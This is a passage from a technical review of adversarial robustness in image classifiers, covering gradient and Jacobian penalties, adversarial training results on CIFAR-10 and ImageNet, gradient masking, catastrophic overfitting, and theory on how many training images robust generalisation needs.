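Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured input gradients on ImageNet validation images. The average L2 norm was 28.7 for an ordinary network and 0.31 for both a network trained with a gradient penalty and an adversarially trained one, so the small gradients did carry over to images outside the training set. Along the path from each clean image towards its attacked version, however, the gradient grew faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one, and the loss ended higher. This suggests that the penalty's main weakness on ImageNet was curvature within the attack budget, not a failure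 to generalise to new images.

### The Jacobian penalty

A Jacobian penalty applies the same idea to the network's outputs instead of its loss. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value. A CIFAR-10 network has ten class scores and 3,072 input values, so $J$ has 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 entries. A typical penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of their squares, $\lambda\sum_{k,i} J_{ki}^2$. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by about $J\delta$. To first order, the true class's lead over class $k$ can shrink by at most $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the difference between their rows of $J$.

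The two penalties differ most when a network is very confident. For the usual cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla_x L = J^{\top}(p - e_y)$$

where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the true class a probability of 99.99%, no entry of $p - e_y$ is larger than 0.0001, and the gradient of the loss is tiny even if the Jacobian is large. A network can therefore satisfy a penalty on the loss gradient by becoming extremely confident on its training images. A Jacobian penalty rules this out, and it does not need the true label.

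Not every constraint on the Jacobian makes a network robust. RobustBench lists a defence called Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks with 93.79% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.26% under AutoAttack. That defence trains the Jacobian to resemble a natural image instead of making it small, so its failure does not show whether penalising the Jacobian's size works. The leaderboard also includes two defences that target curvature. A ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 38.50%, and a much larger wide residual network, trained to keep its loss close to linear, has 52.84%. The difference in size makes it hard to compare the methods.

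### Penalties and adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Finlay and Oberman compared their penalty with 7-step adversarial training, both on a ResNeXt-34. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images with PGD and three other methods, one of which needs no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The table shows the error rates in percent.

| Training | Unaltered images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
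|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 | 2.06 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 | 10.82 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 | 12.10 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 6.45 | 24.92 | 70.41 | 5.22 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 | 5.15 |

Finlay and Oberman say adversarial training is better by about 5 points, but their own figures show a difference of 12.7 points for attacks of size 8/255. At 2/255, the penalised network was only 1.7 points behind the best adversarially trained one, a gap that could be due to chance with 1,000 images. The gap would be expected to widen like this if the linear approximation holds close to the image and fails further out. Even the network trained against attacks of only 2/255 did better than the penalised network at 8/255, and it made fewer errors on unaltered images. The penalty's clear advantage was that training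 took less than half as long as adversarial training.

The gradient-norm penalty and adversarial training look much closer in the later comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with the penalty, and another with 3-step adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, robust accuracy was 39.60% for the penalised network and 42.05% for the adversarially trained one. On unaltered images, the penalised network was more accurate, at 77.74% against 69.81%.

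However, the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline. RobustBench lists a network of the same type, trained on one-step attacks in 2020, that beats both networks in the comparison on both measures, with 83.34% accuracy on unaltered images and 43.21% under AutoAttack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also label their adversarial training with a budget of 4, half the budget of the test, which could have put it at a disadvantage. Their result shows that a penalty alone can produce substantial robustness on CIFAR-10, but not that a penalty comes within 2.5 points of well-tuned adversarial training.

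Their larger experiments on ImageNet suggest why earlier attempts with penalties gave disappointing results. Using a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, they replaced the ReLU units with GELU units, which have a smooth curve instead of a corner. This raised AutoAttack accuracy from 6.8% to 30.0% with the penalty, but only from 31.6% to 32.6% with adversarial training. The penalised ReLU network classified only 16.9% of unaltered images correctly, so it had failed to learn the task. The gradient jumps at a corner, so an optimiser that follows the derivative of the gradient gets poor directions. Such a network belongs in the last row of the two-by-two table, although someone who saw only its robust test accuracy might blame generalisation.

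Both CIFAR-10 comparisons report robust accuracy only on test images. They show which defence was more robust, but not whether the penalised network was also vulnerable on its training images or only on new ones.

### How gradients come to mislead an attack

Gradient masking can be unintentional. The gradient may be zero because an operation rounds its input, or close to zero because the network is very confident. It may also point in a useless direction because the loss curves sharply nearby.

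Finlay and Oberman describe a form of masking that depends only on scale. They use a loss that measures how far the true class's output lies below the highest output of any other class. The smallest harmful perturbation is at least as large as the gap between the current loss and the loss at which errors begin, divided by the loss's steepest slope. Dividing all of a network's outputs by ten makes both the gap and the slope ten times smaller. The guaranteed safe perturbation stays the same and the classifier makes exactly the same mistakes, although its smaller gradients make it look more robust.

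An attack that uses no gradients can expose masking. Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All, a defence listed on RobustBench, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps whenever a small change alters which ones are largest. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but 7.40% under 30 restarts of Square Attack, the random search, and one restart of a gradient-based attack. Adversarial examples made for a different network can also expose it. A defence that adds a block of differential equations to an existing robust network had an accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once the evaluators added attacks computed on the original network. The original network's robust accuracy was 66.56%, so the apparent gain of almost 5 points was actually a loss of more than 2.

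Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks of this kind on their penalised ImageNet network. Its accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew. Attacks computed on an adversarially trained network left it with about 64% accuracy, while attacks computed on the penalised network itself were stronger and left about 54%. Doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's components made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the penalised network's accuracy by 7.1 points and the adversarially trained network's by 6.8, so the penalised network's measured robustness was not noticeably more dependent on the choice of attack.

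Finlay and Oberman made a similar case for their own networks, using gradient-free attacks and estimated bounds on the error. The attacks are the better evidence because the estimated bound failed at 8/255, where it put the strongly penalised network's error at no more than 55.3% but the attacks raised it to 58.7%. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that the bound can fail because $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is hard to estimate.

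### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a kind of masking that a network develops during training. FGSM training minimises the loss at the end of one full-sized step. If the loss is linear along that step, this is the same as adding $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ to the loss, so one-step training and the gradient penalty agree to first order. They differ when the loss curves, because one-step training uses only the loss at the end of the step.

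Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.1 at the image, rises to 3 at a distance of 4 levels and falls back to 0.1 at 8 levels. FGSM jumps straight to 8 levels and produces a harmless image, while PGD with steps of 2 levels reaches the peak after two steps. Training on FGSM images does not penalise this peak, because they never land there. If the loss takes this shape around many images, the network can go from moderate robustness to almost none within a few epochs, while its accuracy on FGSM images stays high or even improves.

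Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues observed such a collapse when they trained a transformer on ImageNet with FGSM, even though they started each attack from a random point. At epoch 43, just before the collapse, the network was only 0.8 points less robust under PGD than the one trained with the gradient penalty. At epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but 9.8% under 100 steps of PGD. The penalised network did not collapse during the 100 epochs of training.

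The word "overfitting" is misleading here because the network has adapted to a particular attack rather than to the training images. A multi-step attack would defeat it on those images too.

One-step training does not always collapse. RobustBench lists two such defences from 2020, both using a pre-activation ResNet-18, with 43.21% and 43.93% accuracy under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' multi-step defence reaches 44.04% with a larger network. But testing a one-step defence against its own training attack is not enough to tell whether it has collapsed.

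### MeanSparse under a better-fitted attack

*MeanSparse* (2024) illustrates how a small amount of masking can affect a comparison between very robust networks. The method inserts an operator next to the activation functions of an adversarially trained network. The operator replaces feature values close to their average with that average. The reasoning is that small variations around the average contribute little to accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them.

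Suppose a feature has an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the operator flattens values within a quarter of a standard deviation of the average, so that anything between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2.0. If the feature's value is 2.06, a tiny change does not affect the output, so the derivative is zero. An attack that follows gradients therefore gets no signal to push the feature up to 2.15, even though that value would pass through the operator unchanged and might help to alter the classification.

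Attackers can get around the flat operator with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The attack computes the network's output normally, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the flat operator with a smooth one, such as the identity function. The gradient is approximate, but it still indicates which way to change the feature. RobustBench reports the results for two networks, using APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD with adaptive step sizes. All figures are robust accuracies on test images at 8/255.

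| Base network | Base network alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack, the operator appeared to improve the networks by 1.57 and 1.01 points, and *MeanSparse* presented the RaWideResNet's 72.08% as a new record for CIFAR-10. Under an attack adapted with BPDA, the modified networks score 0.61 and 2.13 points below the originals. The adapted attack lowers each accuracy by only 2 or 3 points, but this is enough to reverse the conclusion.

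### Generalisation error across training methods

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) mainly studies probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays correct under random perturbations. It also reports the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images for a range of training methods, all attacked with 20 steps of PGD. Adding the gap to the test accuracy gives the training accuracy. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points.

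| Training method | Unaltered test images | PGD, training images | PGD, test images | Gap | AutoAttack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 34.58 | 33.45 | 1.13 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.83 | 74.48 | 49.46 | 25.02 | 46.34 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 69.27 | 53.15 | 16.12 | 48.99 |
| MART | 82.26 | 71.24 | 53.84 | 17.40 | 46.94 |
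| Adversarial logit pairing | 73.98 | 62.52 | 54.08 | 8.44 | 48.41 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 73.96 | 46.53 | 27.43 | 44.01 |

CVaR draws random perturbations and trains on the most damaging of them. MART resembles TRADES but gives more weight to images that are hard for the network to classify. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty on the squared difference between the outputs for the clean and attacked images. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples.

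CVaR's robust accuracy is about a third on both training and test images, with barely a point between them. But it falls from 41.8% under 10 steps of PGD to 33.5% under 20, and to zero under a 20-step attack with a different loss. These are typical signs of gradient masking, although *PRBench* does not describe them that way. The ordinary network has an even smaller gap, because PGD defeats it on every image in both sets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that training on random perturbations generalises better than adversarial training, but for adversarial robustness, these small gaps mostly reflect that there was little or no robustness to carry over.

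Among the methods with real robustness, the gap between training and test robust accuracy is informative, but a smaller gap does not always mean better test results. The gap for adversarial logit pairing is 16.6 points smaller than for plain adversarial training with PGD, but 12.0 of those points come from lower robust accuracy on the training images and only 4.6 from higher robust accuracy on the test images. Its advantage on test images shrinks to 2.1 points under AutoAttack, and its accuracy on unaltered images is almost 10 points lower. TRADES has twice the gap of adversarial logit pairing but is slightly more robust under AutoAttack.

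The gaps for random perturbations should be interpreted differently. For plain adversarial training, *PRBench* reports a probabilistic robustness of 99.63% on test images and a gap of 11.4 points, which would put the figure for training images above 111%. The test figure probably covers only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, while the gap covers all images. If so, much of that gap is the ordinary difference in accuracy between training and test images.

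Zhang, Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the gaps. They assume that the network's outputs and gradients change at a limited rate, and that the learning rate falls in proportion to $1/t$ at step $t$. For $n$ training images and $T$ steps, they bound the difference between the expected loss and the training loss by

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{2\varphi^2 + n\varphi\phi}{\psi(n-1)}\,T$$

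Here $\varphi$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $\psi$ limits how fast its gradient changes. The constant $\phi$ allows for sudden jumps in that gradient, which can occur in adversarial training when a small change in the weights changes which perturbation is worst. As $n$ grows, most of the bound vanishes, but a term of about $\varphi\phi T/\psi$ remains. Training on random perturbations avoids this term, and a penalty on the difference between clean and attacked outputs can reduce it.

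This is consistent with the larger gap for plain adversarial training, but an upper bound cannot show what causes the gap. A run of 200 epochs with batches of 128 has about 78,000 steps, so unless the constants are tiny, the bound is far larger than any gap in the table. The bound also assumes smooth gradients, which ReLU networks do not have.

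## How many training images robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues argued that CIFAR-10 has too few images for robust training. They supported this view with two mathematical models of data and with experiments on smaller training sets.

### The Gaussian model

In the first model an image is a list of $d$ numbers, and there are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. An unknown list $\theta$, the mean vector, describes the typical image of class +1, and $-\theta$ describes the typical image of class −1. Every image is its class's mean plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each number:

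$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad g\sim\mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The noise is spherical, meaning it has the same size in every direction. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its entries have a typical size of 1.

One can learn a linear classifier from $n$ labelled samples by flipping the signs of those from class −1 and averaging all $n$. The average is the weight vector $w$, and the classifier predicts the class from the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a single sample is very likely to give a classifier with at most 1% error on new images if $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

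Robust accuracy can take many more samples. For a budget $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, averaging reaches a robust error of 1% once $n$ exceeds a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. With noise of order $d^{1/4}$, no other method can do much better. If $n$ is below a constant times

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, however much computation it uses. A classifier that always gives the same answer does as well.

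### Why the attack raises the number of samples

Suppose for simplicity that every entry of $\theta$ is +1 or −1. After averaging $n$ samples, each weight equals the correct entry plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The errors in the weights have random signs, so they mostly cancel in the score of an unaltered image. The correct class leads by about $d$ on average.

For the attacker nothing cancels: as with the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attack lowers the lead by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. A weight that consists mostly of noise says little about the class, but its absolute value still counts in this sum. When noise dominates, the average absolute weight is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the lead survives on average only if

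$$d > \varepsilon\cdot 0.8\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,d, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$$

When the weights come from one sample, the scores of new images vary by about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$ around a lead of $d$. One sample is therefore enough for ordinary accuracy even when $\sigma^2$ is as large as a fraction of $\sqrt d$. Substituting this value into the condition above shows that robustness requires a number of samples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

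A worked example uses a million numbers per image (a one-megapixel greyscale photograph), noise of 20 and a budget of 0.25. Its accuracies follow from the formulas.

| Samples averaged | Noise in each weight | Average absolute weight | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15.98 | 99.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 5 | 4.07 | about 100% | 43% |
| 25 | 4 | 3.29 | about 100% | 98% |
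| 100 | 2 | 1.79 | about 100% | about 100% |

With one sample, the attacker removes 0.25 × 15.98, or about 4 units of score per number, which exceeds the lead of 1 per number. With 25 samples, the attacker removes 0.82 per number, and most images keep their class. More samples cannot reduce the average absolute weight below 1, the size of the true entries, but at an average of 1 the attacker removes only a quarter of the lead.

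The proof that no algorithm can avoid this requirement uses the learner's uncertainty about $\theta$. Schmidt and colleagues draw $\theta$ from a Gaussian distribution, so the best estimate of $\theta$ from the $n$ samples is the sample average shrunk towards zero. If no entry of that estimate is larger than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from every image of class +1 and add it to every image of class −1. Given the samples, both classes then have the same distribution centred on zero, so no rule can separate them. The attacker needs only one perturbation per class and does not need to know which classifier the learner chose.

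### What the Gaussian model cannot predict

These formulas do not give the number of training images CIFAR-10 needs. If the worked example is scaled down to CIFAR-10's 3,072 numbers, with the noise scaled in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, one sample gives a robust accuracy of about 54% and four give about 99%, but real networks trained on 50,000 images fail on half of the attacked test images. The lower bound is even less informative at this size. With a budget of a quarter and noise of $d^{1/4}$, its explicit version rules out only training sets of fewer than 0.05 samples. It would rule out training on one sample only if the images had at least about 3.8 million numbers each.

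The upper bound, by contrast, is too high. Its explicit form requires $64\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ samples, or 222 for $d = 3{,}072$ and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.25$, but it assumes noise so low that one sample would be enough. The theorems show how the number of samples needed grows with dimension and budget, but their constants are too loose to estimate the number itself.

Real images also differ from the model in ways that could mean robustness needs fewer or more training images. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the noise in real images may be much smaller than in the model. They also note that the lower bound covers algorithms that must work for most possible values of $\theta$. An algorithm with suitable prior knowledge could need less data, and convolutional layers already build in some such knowledge by applying the same small filter across the whole image. On the other hand,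 CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and the images within each vary in pose, colour and background, so a single mean vector can't describe a class such as cats.

### Binary features and MNIST

On MNIST, adversarial training generalises well from 60,000 digits. Schmidt and colleagues offer a reason with their second model. Every number in an image is either +1 or −1, and it matches the corresponding entry of its class's pattern with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. If $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, one sample is again enough for ordinary accuracy.

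If each of 10,000 numbers agrees with the pattern 60% of the time, so that $\tau = 0.1$, even a linear classifier that matches the pattern exactly has an average lead of only 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 removes 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000 from that lead and reverses almost every decision. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can have a small robust error for budgets above $3\tau$, however much data is available. For smaller budgets, linear classifiers need about $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$ samples, or roughly $\sqrt d$ when the budget is close to $\tau$.

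A threshold removes the problem by replacing every non-negative number with +1 and every negative number with −1 before classification. If the attacker lowers a +1 to 0.7, for example, the threshold restores it to +1. This undoes any attack with a budget below 1, so a single sample gives robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. No such correction exists in the Gaussian model, because the original numbers are not known to be +1 or −1.

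MNIST digits are close to this model, since most of their pixels are almost black or almost white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds, one of which outputs zero for any pixel darker than the training budget. The network then needed far fewer images to reach a given robust accuracy. At a budget of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the thresholds came close to the best published robustness without any change to the training method. On CIFAR-10 the same layer made no significant difference, as one would expect for photographs with many intermediate brightness levels.

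### Training on subsets

Schmidt and colleagues measured the need for data directly by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each subset had equal numbers of images per class and contained all the smaller subsets. SVHN was useful because it has more than 600,000 training images. They trained against PGD attacks of 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other two datasets, and tested against 20 steps on all three. For every subset size and test budget, they report the highest accuracy over several training budgets and, on SVHN, two network sizes.

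On all three data sets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

This is better evidence about real images than the theorems, but the CIFAR-10 curves stop at 50,000 images without levelling off, so they do not show how many would be enough. The experiments also predate the work of Rice and colleagues on robust overfitting, and the choice of checkpoint may have affected the curves. Later researchers tested the explanation more directly by adding unlabelled and generated images to CIFAR-10.

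### Class separation on CIFAR-10

More data can help only if a robust classifier exists. If an attacker could turn a photograph of a cat and one of a dog into the same image, no classifier could be right about both under attack. When the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, this is possible only if the two photographs differ by at most 16 levels at every pixel value.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that CIFAR-10 contains no such pair from different classes. The smallest L-infinity distance between training images of different classes was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 levels. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives 0.27 for a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images without duplicates, and 0.88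 for an MNIST sample of the same size.

So some function classifies all 60,000 images correctly under any allowed attack. The gap can't be due to the lack of such a function, but the function may still be hard to learn. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel value, which is close to 1 for most pairs. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) therefore rejects it as a measure of class separation. The L2 distance between classes did track robust accuracy when the experimenters smoothed MNIST digits or changed the colour saturation of CIFAR-10 images.

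A new image can also be nearer to another class than to its own, because separation guarantees only that the image lies far from other classes. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this misalignment. For example, a frog photographed against an unusual background might be 80 levels from the nearest training ship and 100 from the nearest training frog.

The distance between classes was also a poor guide to training. It sets a limit on the training budget, but *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 at less than a fifth of that limit.

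### Overfitted networks that still generalise

A related question is whether a network that fits every attacked training image must do badly on new ones. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that it need not. For two classes, they show that infinitely many networks minimise the adversarial training loss and also have a small robust error on new images, under these conditions:

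- The two classes lie at least two budgets apart.
- The probability of each class varies smoothly across images and always stays at least $\zeta$ away from one half.
- The budget is less than a sixth of the smallest distance between any two training images.
- The distribution of images is not too concentrated anywhere.
- The number of parameters is at least of order $\zeta^{-d/\alpha}\log(1/\zeta)+n$, where $\alpha$ is the number of times the class probability can be differentiated.

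For $n$ training images and a budget $\delta$, the robust error then exceeds the lowest possible robust error by at most about $3K(4\delta)^d n$, where $K$ is the highest density of images relative to a uniform spread. The excess ordinary error has a similar bound, with $2\delta$ in place of $4\delta$. The difference arises from mislabelled training images. A network that fits one of them under attack is wrong everywhere within $\delta$ of it. An unaltered new image is affected only if it falls in that region, but an attacker can push an image into the region from up to $2\delta$ away from the mislabelled one.

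Shi and colleagues conclude that a gap between robust and ordinary error on new images is inevitable. (This differs from the gap between training and test images.) But their lower bound is proportional to the error of the best possible classifier on unaltered images, so it is zero if the labels contain no noise.

Some of the conditions are hard to meet on CIFAR-10. The budget condition requires every pair of training images to be more than 48 levels apart. The closest pairs from different classes narrowly meet it, at 54 levels apart, but two near-identical photographs of the same car would violate it. The smoothness condition matters more. If the class probabilities stay 0.4 away from one half and can be differentiated 100 times, the formula requires more than a trillion parameters, up to a constant. If they can be differentiated 1,000 times, the extra term falls to about 15.

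The bound gives no usable figure for CIFAR-10. With 50,000 images and a budget of 8/255, $(4\delta)^d n$ is below $10^{-2700}$, which by itself would make robust errors practically impossible. However, $K$ is astronomically large because photographs fill a minute part of the space of possible pixel values. The proof also builds its networks from knowledge of the whole distribution, which is unavailable in training. In principle, then, a network can fit the attacked training images and still be robust, but whether PGD training can find one from 50,000 images remains open.

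### Distance from the training images

If too few images cause the gap, networks should fail most often on test images unlike anything in the training set. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019), using adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They compared images by the activations in a late layer of a network, because distances between raw pixels measure similarity poorly. A test image's distance from the training set was its average distance to the five nearest training images. They then attacked every test image that the network classified correctly.

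On all three data sets, the attack succeeded more often on images farther from the training set. The trend was similar whether the activations came from an ordinary network or a robust one. Overall the attack succeeded on 37.9% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, 9.7% of the MNIST images and 6.4% of the Fashion-MNIST images. The CIFAR-10 figure is probably too low, because combined with the 87.0% accuracy on unaltered images it implies a robust accuracy of 54%, while Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% on their network with 20 steps of PGD.

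The study also compared whole data sets. The estimated divergence between the training and test distributions was 0.571 for CIFAR-10, 0.119 for MNIST and 0.046 for Fashion-MNIST, and the success rates followed the same order. But the budgets also differed between data sets, and a simpler measure, the average distance from test to training images, was slightly lower for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST. Three data sets are too few to settle which measure matters.

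Zhang, Chen and colleagues use the term "blind spots" for regions that the training images don't cover. They tried to move MNIST digits into blind spots by lowering the contrast and brightening the background. The network classified the changed digits as accurately as before but lost most of its robustness. In the table, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the budget shrinks with the contrast. The third column shows the sum of the budget and the new brightness of a background pixel that was originally black.

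| Contrast and added brightness | Budget | Brightest background the attacker can reach | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.30 | 98.2% | 9.70% |
| 0.9, none | 0.27 | 0.32 | 98.3% | 15.20% |
| 0.8, none | 0.24 | 0.34 | 98.4% | 52.30% |
| 0.7, none | 0.21 | 0.36 | 98.4% | 82.45% |
| 0.9, plus 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 98.5% | 82.50% |
| 0.8, plus 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 98.5% | 95.45% |
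| 0.7, plus 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 98.1% | 99.95% |

The success rate rises steadily with the third column, and most of the rise comes just above 0.30, the budget used in training. We would expect this if the network had learned a threshold near 0.30, like the one in the binary model, and the attack worked once it could raise the background above that threshold. Distance from the training set explains the pattern less well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that, by their own measure, the changed digits were hardly any farther from the training images, so distance could not reliably identify them.

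For CIFAR-10, the only evidence is the correlation. It is consistent with a shortage of training images, but unusual photographs may also be harder for other reasons. For example, a photograph of a frog half hidden by leaves is far from most training images of frogs, but it also shows less of the frog.

### The law of robustness

Another line of theory relates the number of training images to the size of the network. It measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that a function's output can change per unit of L2 distance in its input. A small $L$ limits how much any small perturbation can change the output.

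*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that fitting noisy $d$-dimensional data smoothly takes about $d$ times as many parameters as merely fitting it. Fitting $n$ points takes about $n$ parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, or 154 million for CIFAR-10, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, but nobody knows how well photographs do. Isoperimetry is a property of Gaussian and similar distributions under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data.

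Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop that assumption and obtain weaker results for any bounded data. $L$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ with $p$ parameters, and at least of order $n^{1/d}$ with any number of parameters. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.0035, and doubling the number of images would raise it by about 0.02%. The second bound becomes large only when the number of images grows faster than exponentially with the dimension.

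Both results concern how smoothly a function can fit its training data, not how robust it is on new images. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection as an open problem, which *Does Order Matter* (February 2026) takes up for squared loss and L2 perturbations. Its argument begins with labels that contain unavoidable noise of variance $\sigma^2$. On new images, no function can have an expected loss below $\sigma^2$, with or without an attack. If a function fits the training labels with average loss $\hat R_0$, an attack with budget $\rho$ can raise its training loss to at most $(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\rho)^2$. The difference between test and training loss under attack is therefore at least

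$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\rho\big)^2$$

With a noise variance of 0.25, a training loss of 0.01 and $L\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. So a smooth function that fits noisy labels resists the attack on its training images but must do worse on new ones. If $L\rho$ is 0.4, the bound falls to zero, because the attack could then do as much damage on the training images.

*Does Order Matter* then turns such a gap into a lower bound on $L$ using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. Over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is still of order $n^{1/d}$, as in the work of Wu and colleagues, whatever the budget. Restricting the analysis to functions with small robust loss gives a bound that does depend on the budget. That bound is useful only if the training loss is below the noise by more than several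 error terms, one of which is a constant times $n^{-1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.9965, and the training loss can be below the noise by at most 1, so the bound is uninformative for a data set of this size unless the constant is below about 1.

The result also does not show that larger networks generalise more robustly. The number of parameters does not appear in the new bounds, and *Does Order Matter* notes that it enters only with an extra assumption such as isoperimetry. The bounds establish how steep a function must be, but not that a smoother one would be robust on new images or that training would find it. The paper has no experiments and leaves open the extension to cross-entropy, the loss that most CIFAR-10 defences use. Rice and colleagues' wider network had a lower robust test error, but they did not measure its Lipschitz constant, so the improvement cannot confirm the law.

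## Memorising noise in individual training images

A shortage of training images can explain why a network misses the robust features it needs on new images, but not how it resists attack on nearly all of its training images. It could do so by relying on noise features, such as a bright speck in one photograph of a truck. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (first posted in 2023), Li and Li (2025) prove that adversarial training ends up relying on such features in a simplified model of images.

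Li and Li begin with a construction that shows how easily a classifier can combine good ordinary accuracy with memorised robustness. They start with a classifier that is accurate on unaltered images but not robust, and change its answers only within the attack budget around each training image, where the new classifier returns that image's label. The new classifier resists every allowed attack on the training images. On new images, it is about as accurate as the original and about as vulnerable to attack. For $N$ training images of $D$ numbers each, a ReLU network can approximate this classifier with about $ND$ extra parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Li and Li also prove that for some data distributions, robustness on new images requires a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $D$. This is a worst-case result and does not show that photographs require so many.

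### One signal patch among noise patches

The construction does not show that training would find such a classifier. To study training, Li and Li use two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and images made of patches of $d$ numbers each. One patch contains the class signal $\alpha y w^*$, where $w^*$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the signal's strength. The other patches contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ and no component along $w^*$. In a photograph of a cat, the signal patch might show the whiskers and the noise patches the background.

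The network has $m$ filters, $w_1$ to $w_m$. It multiplies each filter with each patch, raises the result to an odd power $q$ of at least 3, and adds up the results. For an image $X$ with patches $X[j]$, the score in favour of the correct class is

$$y f(X) = \tfrac12\big(\alpha^q\, U + V\big), \qquad U=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\langle w_r, w^*\rangle^q, \qquad V=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{noise}}\langle w_r, yX[j]\rangle^q$$

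$U$ measures how well the filters match the signal, and it is the same for every image. $V$ measures how well they match the noise in one particular image. The network classifies the image correctly if $U + V$ is positive, so it can succeed by learning the signal or by memorising the noise.

During training, the attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along $w^*$. The best attack with an L2 budget $\delta$ shortens the signal from $\alpha$ to $\alpha-\delta$ and leaves $V$ unchanged.

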